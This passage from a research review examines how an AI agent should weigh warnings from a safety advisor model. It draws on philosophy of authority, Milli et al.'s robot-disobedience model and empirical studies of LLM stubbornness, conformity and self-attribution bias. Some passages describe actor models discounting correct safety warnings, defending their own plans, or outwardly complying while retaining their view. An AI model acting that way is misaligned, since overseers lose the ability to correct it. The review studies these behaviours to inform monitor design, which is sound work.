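independent ones. Three advisors with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people on each. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. They were all wrong on 51 questions, and when they were unanimous they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on more than 99.9% of unanimous verdicts. An actor that treats several all-clears as separate pieces of evidence will therefore be much too confident.

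Individual pairs vary widely around these averages. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested four pairs of models on difficult science questions. Among the questions that at least one model got wrong, the share where both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%, depending on the pair. A developer can't infer a suitable pairing from company names or accuracy scores, and has to test the actor and the advisor together on cases with known answers.

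### Should the actor weigh advice at all?

So far, we have treated a warning as evidence for the actor to combine with its own. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority leads to a different way of taking advice. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, as Placani (2021) explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, is that an authority is normally legitimate if people act more in line with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by judging those reasons themselves. This does not apply to matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well.

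A legitimate directive then replaces the reasons it was meant to take into account. In Placani's example, the board of a yacht club bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who accepts the board's authority doesn't weigh the ban against the pleasure of using an inflatable slide, because the board already considered that pleasure when it decided on the ban.

Raz also argues from accuracy, in a passage that Lackey (2018) quotes in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Suppose someone makes mistakes more often than an authority does. They form their own view first, then give the authority's view some extra weight when it disagrees. They make mistakes as rarely as the authority when its view prevails, but keep their higher error rate when their own does. They can match the authority's record only by always following it.

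Suppose the actor misjudges 20% of drafts and the advisor misjudges 10%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 26% of drafts, and the advisor is right in 69% of those disagreements. Always following the advisor gives an error rate of 10%, while following it in a random half of the disagreements gives 15%. The actor can beat 10% only if it picks the right side in more than 69% of disagreements. In his argument, Raz assumes that the actor has no further information that would help it do so.

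Grundmann makes this condition explicit in *Preemptive Authority*. If an expert has already considered all of a layperson's evidence, adding that evidence to the expert's verdict counts it twice. The layperson should then set it aside, unless there is reason to believe that the expert hasn't seen some of it, that the verdict rests on matters outside the expert's field, or that several answers are equally rational. This brings Raz's view close to the Bayesian one. An actor should give its own view zero weight if the advisor has already used everything the actor knows, and used it well, but it should use any evidence the advisor hasn't considered.

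Lackey objects that someone who has set aside their own reasons can't reject an absurd verdict. Her example is a trusted pastor who tells a member of his church that women are morally inferior to men. Grundmann replies that an authority replaces only reasons within its own field, so people can still reject a claim on other grounds. He adds that some absurd-sounding claims are true, such as Einstein's about simultaneity. So an actor shouldn't dismiss a warning only because it sounds strange. If an advisor warns that reading a log file will erase a database, the actor needs independent evidence about what the command does before dismissing the warning.

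Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) applies the dispute to people who take advice from AI and argues for weighing. A system with a strong record can appear to have considered everything, so users may stop noticing what it left out. Lange would have users defer unless the question lies outside the system's tested field, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence the system probably didn't consider. In practice this comes close to Grundmann's position, and an actor could use much the same list of exceptions.

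Darwall (2011) argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that doing better by following someone is the wrong kind of reason for that person to have authority over you. By the same logic, accuracy alone doesn't give a safety advisor the right to command the actor. But the company that runs both models can instruct the actor to obey the advisor, and the actor's reason to comply would then come from the company.

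### When a robot should disobey

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, give a mathematical case for weighing. In their model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take some action, and the robot may obey or do something else. The robot wants what the person wants but doesn't know what that is, and has to infer it from the orders. The person gives better orders more often than worse ones but sometimes errs, with

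P(order *a*) ∝ exp(value of *a* / β)

where a larger β means more mistakes. After many orders, the robot may know the person's preferences well enough to recognise an order that conflicts with them.

Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never does worse, on average, than one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the person never gives a suboptimal order. If the person errs, the robot can do better than an obedient one only by sometimes disobeying, and as it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for the person. This doesn't conflict with Raz's argument, which assumes the agent has no further information, because the robot also has the history of orders.

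The proof assumes that the robot has an accurate model of what people might care about. Milli and colleagues show in simulations that a robot whose model omits something the person values disobeys more than it should, and can do worse than one that always obeys. A robot whose model includes irrelevant considerations obeys more than it needs to, but still does better than one that always obeys. As a safeguard, they suggest that the robot obey for the first few rounds and record whether it would have chosen the same action after seeing a single order. If its model is adequate, it should nearly always have chosen the same action. If it didn't, the model probably leaves something out, and the robot should keep obeying. With this test and ten rounds of obedience, the robot with the incomplete model did better than without the test. Milli and colleagues conclude that, for now, designers should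 make robots err on the side of obedience.

Other assumptions limit what the result implies for safety advice. The robot shares the person's goals, so the theorem gives no assurance about an actor that wants something else. In the main analysis, each round is also independent of the next, so a mistaken act of disobedience affects only one round, whereas an actor that publishes patients' identifiers can't take them back. Finally, the robot's orders come from the person whose preferences define success, but a safety advisor is another fallible model and may misjudge what that person wants.

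### When the actor sets the weight

Developers add a safety advisor because the agent's own judgement may be faulty. If the agent then decides how much weight to give the advice, it relies on that same judgement, so any fault in it can also distort the weight it chooses.

Suppose an actor's search for names catches 80% of harmful drafts. When the actor receives a warning but the search finds nothing, it calculates a risk of 7%, below its 9% threshold, and publishes. If the actor instead works with reports where the danger always comes from case numbers, which its search can't detect, the true risk is 27%, but it still calculates 7%. A warning could correct the actor only if the actor gave it enough weight, and its confidence in the search prevents that.

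The actor can get each of the other figures wrong in the same way. If it thinks harm is only twice as bad as losing the benefit, when it is really ten times as bad, its threshold is 33%, and it ignores a warning even when it correctly puts the risk at 27%. An actor that learns the advisor's reliability from experience has to judge which warnings were correct. If it recognises only 5 of the 180 correct warnings among the 670, because it doesn't regard case numbers as identifiers, it will conclude that warnings are right less than 1% of the time, and further experience will reinforce that mistake.

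The philosopher Paulina Sliwa, whom Lackey quotes, describes this problem in people. Someone who worries that their moral judgement is biased can't rely on further reflection to correct it, because the reflection may be biased too and may help them explain the advice away. On this view, moral advice is useful because it ends deliberation. Lackey's example is someone who is bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is good at it. If they weigh the colleague's opinion against their own beliefs, sexism may affect both the beliefs and the weighing.

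An actor that replaces its own judgement with the advisor's still has to decide when to defer. Placani argues that a person has to be able to know that an authority is legitimate, and often can't. An actor that follows Raz has to judge whether the advisor is more reliable than it is and whether a case falls within the advisor's field. One that follows Grundmann or Lange can exempt itself by deciding that it has evidence the advisor lacks. Deferring requires fewer judgements than fully weighing the advice, but a faulty actor can still get them wrong.

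The developer can set the weight instead, by measuring how often the advisor catches what this actor misses and deciding in advance how bad each kind of mistake would be and what threshold to use. This keeps the actor's mistaken confidence from affecting the result. But a rule set in advance can't account for what the actor has just learned, such as that a colleague has already replaced the case numbers. To use that information, the developer has to let the actor make exceptions and rely on its judgement about when they apply.

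## What do language models do when another model disagrees with them?

Language models can be both stubborn and easily swayed. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found both faults in Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. They asked it 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, each with two possible answers, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. After Gemma answered, a second prompt gave it the answer of another language model, described as trained on the same data and right on (for example) 70% of such questions. Gemma could then keep its own answer or change it.

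The researchers invented the advisor and its answers so they could make it agree or disagree with Gemma. In a third version, they withheld the advisor's answer. They set its stated accuracy at levels from 50%, which is chance, to 100%. They also varied whether Gemma could see its own first answer, either leaving it in the conversation or replacing it with "xx", which left Gemma with no record of it.

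The researchers measured Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, rather than by asking it. They rescaled those probabilities to match how often Gemma was right, which was about three-quarters of the time.

### Too stubborn and too easily swayed

When the advisor disagreed, Gemma changed its answer in 85.0% of cases if its first answer was hidden and in 39.2% if it was visible. Some of these changes had nothing to do with the advice, because the model picks its answers partly at random. The reported averages imply that without advice, Gemma changed about 12% of its answers when the first answer was hidden. It changed none when the first answer was visible. Disagreement therefore added about 73 percentage points when the answer was hidden and 39 when it was visible.

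Showing Gemma its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on average, although this gave it no new information. This choice-supportive bias made Gemma less likely to change its answer. But whether or not the first answer was visible, Gemma switched more often when the advisor's stated accuracy was higher.

With the answer hidden, the opposite fault appears. Suppose a model has a confidence of *c* in its answer, and an advisor with accuracy *q* prefers the other option. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should become

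c(1 − q) / (c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q)

If *c* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.7, this is 0.24/0.38, or 0.63. The model should be less sure but keep its answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that disagreement moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule warrants. Here the warranted drop is 0.17. A drop 2.58 times as large, 0.43, would leave the confidence at 0.37 and make the model switch answers.

The ratio is an average over many questions and several levels of accuracy, and it can't hold in every case. If the advisor were right 90% of the time, the warranted drop would be 0.49, and a drop 2.58 times as large would push the confidence below zero.

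Gemma handled agreement much better, changing its confidence 1.10 times as much as it should have. For example, when an advisor with 70% accuracy agrees, a confidence of 0.80 should rise to 0.90, and a change 1.10 times as large would raise it to 0.91. So Gemma didn't favour advice that supported its view, at least when its first answer was hidden. When that answer was visible, Gemma's confidence was usually above 0.9 already, which left little room to detect such a bias.

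Gemma overreacted to disagreement, but only up to a certain confidence. Below that threshold, Gemma almost always switched to the advisor's answer, and above it, Gemma abruptly stopped switching. With two options, a model that follows Bayes' rule should switch only if the advisor's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. The thresholds for advisors with 50%, 60% and 70% accuracy should therefore be 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, but Gemma's thresholds, where it switched half the time, were 0.77, 0.92 and 0.96. At a confidence of 0.92, a model should still be 88% sure of its answer after an advisor with 60% accuracy disagrees. Gemma often switched even when the advisor had 50% accuracy, which is no better than a coin toss and gives no reason to switch.

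The two faults can coexist because they push in opposite directions. Kumaran and colleagues estimated that, after allowing for the boost from seeing its own answer, Gemma still moved 2.0 times as far as it should have in response to disagreement. In the example above, the visible answer would add roughly 0.21 to the starting confidence of 0.80 and the advice would subtract 0.34, leaving 0.67, close to the correct 0.63. On average, Gemma's confidence after disagreement ended 0.30 too low with its answer hidden and 0.09 too high with it visible, so it was more accurate with both faults than with only one.

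This balance isn't a general property of language models, as results from other models show.

| Model | Changed answer, first answer hidden | Changed answer, first answer visible | Change in confidence relative to Bayes' rule, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measured |

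GPT-4o preferred its own answer when it received no advice, but disagreement from the advisor overrode that preference. A small DeepSeek model couldn't use the advice. It changed its answer more often when the advisor agreed with it (47.2%) than when the advisor disagreed (33.7%).

Newer work also finds that models overreact to new information. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models chose which experiments to run next, and the first results, which were experimental data rather than advice, largely overwrote their prior beliefs. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models follow Bayes' rule fairly well by default, but that weak evidence arriving after strong evidence sharply lowered the probability they gave to a conviction. Under Bayes' rule, the order shouldn't matter.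 If actors treat warnings the same way, a safety advisor that adds a minor concern after a serious one could leave the actor less worried than if the advisor had raised only the serious one.

### Why a model prefers its own answer

Gemma reconsidered the question even when it could see an earlier answer, so simple copying does not explain its stubbornness. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with a task that Gemma always gets right unaided, picking the even number from a pair. In some runs they put the wrong number into the conversation as though Gemma had chosen it. If Gemma were only copying, it would have kept the planted answer as often as its own. Instead, it changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time and its own, correct answer 8.8% of the time. It still kept the planted mistake about a quarter of the time, though some of those runs included advice that supported the mistake.

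Another possibility is that models may give more weight to text in the prompt than to facts learned in training. The researchers tested this by inventing cities and listing all their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the answer and the evidence were visible. The bias remained. Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed 17.2% of answers when they were visible and 33.2% when they were hidden.

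Telling Gemma that the first answer came from a different model removed the bias. Gemma then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Yaniv's explanation for why people discount advice is that they can recall the reasons for their own opinion. That doesn't explain this result, because the visible answer was a single letter with no reasons. The result looks more like Soll and Mannes's finding that people treat an estimate differently when it is their own.

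Other studies have found the same preference using different methods. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, by Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, tested 19 models on tasks adapted from psychology and found that they may remember or evaluate options in ways that favour their earlier choices. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that every model tested was more confident in an answer that appeared as its own than in the same answer in the user's message. It recommends moving the answer into the user's message before asking a model how sure it is.

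Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models may instead overreact to disagreement because training on human preferences makes them too deferential, a fault known as sycophancy. But they point out that a sycophantic model should also overreact to agreement, and that it shouldn't become stubborn when it can see its own answer. Sycophancy could therefore be at most part of the explanation.

### Advice before or after the actor commits itself

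If actors behave like Gemma, a safety advisor will influence them more before they have written down a plan than afterwards. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because the advice always came after a first answer, which the researchers sometimes deleted. For a model like GPT-4o, the timing might hardly matter.

Giving an advisor more influence isn't always an improvement, because its false alarms gain influence too. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma often deferred to an advisor that was only guessing. An advisor consulted early also has no plan to inspect. For example, it can't point out that a draft report contains case numbers if the actor hasn't written the draft.

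A developer could let the actor write its plan, send the plan to the advisor, and then ask the actor for a decision in a fresh conversation that attributes the plan to another agent. This should make the actor less likely to stick with the plan because it wrote it, but the actor would still overreact to disagreement. Removing only the first bias made Gemma's confidence less accurate, so the developer would have to measure how the actor responds to false alarms before adopting the change.

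Consulting the advisor only when the actor says it is unsure saves effort, but may miss errors the actor is confident about. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question, rated their confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. In the four models that answered without extended reasoning, a correct answer received a higher rating than a wrong one only 53 to 65% of the time, where 50% would be chance. Four reasoning models showed the same general pattern.

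Kumaran examined two Gemma models and found that their internal activity just after an answer indicated whether they would later keep or change it, even though no prompt had yet mentioned that choice. An actor that decides when to ask for advice might therefore not ask about the actions it is most set on taking, whether or not they are safe.

### Correct feedback that fails

Gemma's advisor recommended a specific answer, but often an advisor can only point out that something is wrong. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models then make less use of correct advice than they could. Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, attempted nine sets of problems. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake without revealing the correct answer, which it had been given, sometimes with a full solution. The models had up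 to ten rounds to correct themselves.

The models improved quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared the final scores with an estimate of what each model would have scored had it absorbed all the feedback. Even the best models fell 15–25% short of that estimate on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3–8% short on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gap there is a handful of problems. Another model, o4-mini, classified the problems that the two Claude versions never solved. It attributed 63–100% of them to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback, depending on the task and the version.

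Not all of this is resistance, since a model can understand what is wrong with its solution and still be unable to find the right one. That probably explains the worst results, in which no model got above 20% on multiplication under unfamiliar rules. Multiple-choice questions are better evidence of resistance, because a model that has been told three times that its answer is wrong can find the correct one among four options by elimination. Jiang and colleagues found that models often kept returning to the same one or two wrong options instead. Every earlier answer was still in the conversation, as in Kumaran and colleagues' visible condition.

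However, confidence didn't predict which problems a model would fail to correct, whereas for Gemma it strongly predicted whether the model would change its answer. The two measures of confidence differ. Jiang and colleagues averaged the probability of every word or symbol in the model's first response, which may reveal little about how sure the model was of its answer.

Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME when it received detailed explanations, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. A safety advisor that says only "unsafe" gives similarly limited feedback, because the actor still has to work out what to do instead.

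More recent results also suggest that models use much of the feedback they receive. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested how well models improve faulty responses with and without feedback. On naturalistic examples, a large model fixed the problem 70% of the time without feedback and 89% with it. A small model improved more, from 26% to 53%, but even with feedback it failed to fix nearly half of the problems.

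### Disagreement from several models

Some systems have more than one advisor, and models yield more often as the number of objectors grows. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model answered questions alone, then again after reading views attributed to other models. The table shows how often models switched from a correct answer to the wrong one shown as their peers' choice.

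| What the peers said | MMLU (general knowledge) | GPQA (difficult science) | SimpleQA (obscure facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gave a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Most gave a wrong answer, one was right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four peers gave the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to defend. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked only at answers that a model had kept when one peer disagreed. When four peers disagreed, models still abandoned 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. Four models whose errors have a correlation of 0.56, like the leading models described earlier, provide only about as much evidence as 1.5 independent models. Giving in to them is therefore less reasonable than giving in to four independent sources would be.

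Larger models changed their answers after another model disagreed about as often as smaller ones did. Whether a model could check the answer itself mattered more. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, models changed their answers much less in the subjects they were good at. On SimpleQA, they gave up a number or a date more readily than a person's name.

The evidence is mixed on whether one correct peer helps a model resist a wrong majority. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, one peer with the right answer made models less likely to conform to the others. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites a similar result on visual tasks, but also a study of multiple-choice questions in which a single correct ally made most models conform more. Adding one reliable advisor to several poor ones may therefore not protect the actor.

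Models also differ widely in how often they give in. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share of agents that gave in to a majority ranged from 8% for one Qwen model to 90% for a Llama model. The researchers also looked inside the models for traces of the premise each agent had started with. In that Qwen model, the trace was at least as strong in agents that gave in as in agents whose peers had agreed with them, while in the Llama model it was much weaker in agents that gave in. The researchers present this as an observation rather than a firm finding, but it raises the possibility that an actor can comply with advice while keeping its original view, and might return to that view later in a long task.

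### Telling good objections from bad ones

A developer can easily make a model harder to sway, but this usually also makes it harder to correct. Hussain and Nielbo measured how often a model kept a right answer when its peers were wrong and how often it gave up a wrong answer when its peers were right. Each of the five methods that asked for an immediate answer improved one measure and worsened the other. The strongest published method, which told models to reflect, raised the share of correct answers they kept on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points but lowered the share of corrections they accepted by 15.3 points.

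An instruction of this kind can only shift a model towards its own answer or towards its peers', because it gives the model no new way to tell which is right. Asking models to work through the question step by step sometimes gave them one. In the MMLU subjects where models could reliably derive the answer, they kept 7.2 points more of their correct answers and accepted 9.6 points more corrections. On GPQA and SimpleQA, where their reasoning was less dependable or no use, it produced the same trade-off as the other methods. An actor that can search a draft for identifiers is closer to the case of those MMLU subjects, provided that the search covers the problem the advisor raised.

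Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, worked out how selective a model has to be for disagreement to help. Suppose a model's first answers are right with probability *a*. When something disagrees with it, it changes a share *h* of its right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones. On yes-or-no questions, its accuracy changes by

(1 − a) × b − a × h

so it improves only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a). A model that starts out 90% accurate has to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. In one test, GPT-4o-mini began with 91.8% of its answers right. After disagreement that came with a short argument, it corrected 70.0% of its mistakes but abandoned 27.7% of its right answers, and because it had so many more right answers to lose, its accuracy fell by 19.7 points.

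Most models failed to respond selectively when another model disagreed with them. Tang and Lin gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and contracts, each with a passage that contained the evidence. A second assistant then gave the opposite answer without any reason. When the prompt described that assistant as a specialist, accuracy fell for all five models, by 1.9 to 16.1 points. For Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the disagreement itself caused the loss, not the specialist description.

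Four newer models answered 250 questions under slightly different prompts. GPT-5.6-terra lost 8.8 points of accuracy and Grok 4.5 lost 4.8. Only Claude Opus 4.8 was selective enough to avoid a loss, and it hardly ever changed an answer. Newer models are therefore not necessarily better at handling disagreement. Opus 4.8's result also doesn't show that it would respond well to correct warnings, since a model that almost never changes its answers will miss most corrections.

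These models changed their answers far less often than Gemma did. GPT-5.6-terra, for example, reversed 13.6% of its answers after the specialist disagreed. The older GPT-4o-mini reversed only 7.4% under the same conditions, so progress since 2025 doesn't explain the difference from Gemma. The tasks are probably more important. Tang and Lin's models had a relevant passage to consult and usually answered correctly, while Gemma answered questions about obscure cities and had been told how accurate its advisor was.

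Tang and Lin's assistant also disagreed with every answer, right or wrong, so its disagreement carried no information and a model would have done well to ignore it. A useful safety advisor objects more often when the actor is wrong. The better advisor in the earlier example flagged harmful drafts 18 times as often as safe ones, so an actor that stopped at every warning would also stop 18 times as often on harmful drafts, without having to judge the warnings itself. In these experiments, the actor had to work out which objections were right with no help from the pattern of objections, so the losses would overstate the damage from a competent advisor.

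### From questions to actions

Latitude questions differ from safety decisions in ways that could affect how a model responds to disagreement. Each latitude question has one correct answer, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. An actor choosing whether to publish a report may have spent hours on the task, has instructions to finish it, and can't take the report back. Training to avoid harm might also make the actor respond more strongly to a safety warning than to a disagreement about geography.

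There is better evidence that models' preference for their own answers extends to their actions. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) asked ten frontier models to rate actions taken while operating a computer, proposed changes to code, and cases in which an agent might leak information. Models often rated the same action more favourably when the conversation presented it as their own. The effect was strongest for actions they had just generated and much weaker, or absent, for actions written by people or other models. Tests that use prewritten harmful plans will therefore tend to underestimate how strongly an actor defends its own. The study measured ratings rather than responses to a warning, but an actor that underrates the danger of its plan will initially disagree more with the advisor.

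How selective the actor needs to be also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In the earlier example, 2% of the reports are harmful. If an advisor objected to every report and both mistakes were equally bad, the actor would have to stop on harmful drafts more than 49 times as often as on safe ones for the objections to help. If publishing a harmful draft is ten times as bad as dropping a safe one, that threshold falls to 4.9. GPT-4o-mini would still not meet it, since it changed wrong answers only about 2.5 times as often as right ones in the test described above. With that selectivity, indiscriminate objections would help only if publishing a harmful draft were more than about 20 times as bad as dropping a safe one.

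## Do the advisor's confidence and standing change how far it is heeded?

When the content of advice is hard to check, an actor may judge it by how confident or authoritative the advisor seems. People do this even with overconfident advisors. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) gave college students two fictional financial advisors' forecasts of how likely various stocks were to rise. One advisor's estimates matched the results reasonably well, while the other's were too extreme. Students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor in all three experiments. Wake Forest University (2001) reported that the forecasts covered 24 stocks and that two-thirds of the students would rather hire the overconfident advisor. Price and Stone attribute this to a *confidence heuristic*, the assumption that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more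 often.

Confidence can also backfire when the speaker turns out to have made a mistake. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues asked people to judge two witnesses to a car accident, one confident and one hesitant. According to the British Psychological Society, people found the confident witness more credible at first. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the hesitant witness more credible.

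The two results are compatible if people rely on an advisor's confidence only until they can check it. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested this with 377 people, who estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each participant had a fictional advisor who was either confident (about 95% sure) or hesitant (about 30% sure), and either right about all five photographs or wrong about all five. Some participants learned after each photograph whether the advisor had been right, some could pay to find out, and the rest never learned. The table shows the average weight participants gave to the advice.

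| Feedback about the advisor | Confident advisor | Hesitant advisor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available for a fee | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance. With free feedback, accuracy mattered instead, and participants gave a weight of 0.82 to advisors who were right and 0.53 to those who were wrong. Without feedback, they gave both almost the same weight.

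Confidence also discouraged people from checking. When feedback cost a lottery ticket, 53% of participants with a hesitant advisor bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident advisor. Confidence can therefore keep people from finding out that an advisor is overconfident.

Feedback matters in the same way when the advisor is a language model. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who learned the correct answers adjusted their reliance to how reliable the model was, while those who didn't made no significant adjustment.

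### Records, wording and labels

An actor can learn about its advisor from a record of how many past warnings proved correct when checked, from the advisor's wording, or from a label. Suppose a safety advisor warns that a draft report contains identifiers. The developer might add that 27% of the advisor's warnings turn out to be correct. The advisor might express its confidence about this draft by writing that it "certainly" or "possibly" contains identifiers. The message might also carry the label "privacy expert", which identifies the speaker but doesn't show how often that speaker is right.

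Wording is an unreliable guide to how sure a speaker is. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes strengthening phrases, such as "I am sure", from hedges, such as "might". People strengthen a statement to persuade and hedge to be polite. They also hedge more when addressing someone of higher status or discussing serious consequences. An advisor model trained on human writing could therefore hedge most when the danger is greatest.

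Models respond to an advisor's stated record. Gemma switched answers more often when Kumaran and colleagues stated a higher accuracy for its advisor. Models also respond to labels, even when the advice is identical.

### Who is speaking

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, asked four models 300 yes-or-no questions about short passages, 300 that required several steps of reasoning, and 300 that asked for a moral judgement. In the prompt, the researchers told the models that one, three, five or nine friends, domain experts or other language models had all given a particular answer. They chose that answer at random, so it was right about half the time regardless of who was said to have given it.

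The table shows how often models gave the wrong answer when nine others had supposedly given it. The first column shows their error rate without any advice, which varied between models.

| Type of question | No advice | Nine other models | Nine experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a passage | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| Several steps of reasoning | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| Moral judgement | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

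Friends had about as much influence as other models, so the experts' influence came from their expertise, not from being human. For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers could also measure the probability of each answer. On the passage questions, nine mistaken experts typically multiplied the odds of their answer by about 2,900, compared with 40 for nine mistaken models.

In a second experiment, one person and one model gave opposite answers. The tested models seldom changed their original answer (7.1% of the time on passage questions when the person was an expert). When they did change it, they moved to the person's answer 81–95% of the time if the person was an expert, depending on the type of question, but only 28–40% of the time if the person was a friend.

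Following nine experts may be reasonable, since nine real experts who agreed would usually be right and the models couldn't know that these answers were random. The experiment measures how much a label moves models, but not whether they give it too much weight. The experts were also always human, so an actor might treat a model described as a safety expert differently. In Tang and Lin's tests, calling the second assistant a specialist wasn't what swayed Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.0 Flash. An actor also needs a way to verify a label, because an attacker can claim to be an expert.

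An earlier experiment, now mainly of historical interest, found a much smaller effect. In *Human aversion?* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025), an agent built on GPT-4 combined numerical predictions from two sources. The prompt identified each source as a person or a machine-learning model, or left it unidentified, and included how both had performed in the previous round. When the sources had similarly high error rates, calling one human lowered the weight the agent gave it by about 1.5 points out of 100 compared with leaving it unidentified. Calling it a machine made no clear difference. Larger errors in the previous round also lowered a source's weight.

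Each extra unit of error lowered the weight the agent gave a source by 0.289 points for a human and 0.301 for a machine, so Feng and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that the agent punished people's errors more severely. They also warn that the agent's reported trust in a source didn't match the weight it gave. The evidence for this is mixed, because labeling the source as human clearly lowered only the weight in one test but lowered both weight and reported trust in another.

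Labels sometimes have little effect on more recent models. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three models to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. People gave fallacious comments an average of 3.35 out of 5 when they believed a person had written them and 2.53 when they believed an AI had. The ratings from GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed with the label.

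The results may differ because these models could read the whole argument, whereas Bajaj and Tiganj's models received only a yes or no from each source. But Nahar and colleagues didn't test an expert label, the only label that had much effect in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiments. Such a label may sway even a model that has reasoned correctly, since *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites research in which apparent experts overrode a model's correct reasoning.

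### Confident wording and precise figures

The effect of confident wording alone is harder to measure, because experiments often change something else too. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), a judge model reads a neutral explanation of a true answer and a forceful defence of a false one. The defence expresses no doubt, but it is also emotional, so either quality could sway the judge. A cleaner test would present the same warning about the same draft twice, once with "certainly" and once with "possibly".

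The evidence is better for statistics that make a claim look certain. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace discussion in which several sources disagreed about a figure, such as a company's customer retention rate. They changed how one source presented its estimate and measured how far the model moved towards it. A score of 0 meant the model's estimate matched the average of the other sources' estimates, and 1 meant it adopted the figure from the source whose presentation had changed.

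In one version, the source reported a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400, when the interval should have been roughly 60 times wider. Across all the topics, adding impossible statistics to a plausible description of methods gave the source about 74% as much extra influence as adding valid statistics. But technical jargon that didn't suit the subject had little effect on the models.

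When the models reviewed the claim by itself, they identified the impossible interval 95–100% of the time. In the discussion, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned it only 12–29% of the time, and often endorsed the source anyway.

Pradhan and Goley then told the models exactly which statistical checks to make. They concluded that this produced blanket scepticism, because models that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. Their figures suggest some models were more selective. GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and 0.04 for valid ones, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 0.39 and 0.18. But two open-weight models relied more on both kinds. A developer would also rarely know in advance which checks to name.

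An advisor that reports a risk of 87.3% may gain influence over agents because the number is so precise, even if nobody has tested whether its scores are accurate.

### Learning from an advisor's mistakes

Models don't always use an advisor's record, even though seeing its past mistakes could help an actor correct for its overconfidence. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small models five past questions with answers from two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. The models then received a new question with both peers' answers and reasoning. After training models on such problems, the researchers swapped the peers' roles for the new question, so the previously reliable peer was now wrong. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse, but accuracy changed by at most about 5 percentage points because the models were judging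 the latest answers and largely ignoring the record.

They didn't judge those answers very well. When both peers were wrong about the new question, accuracy fell from 84–87% to 20–49%.

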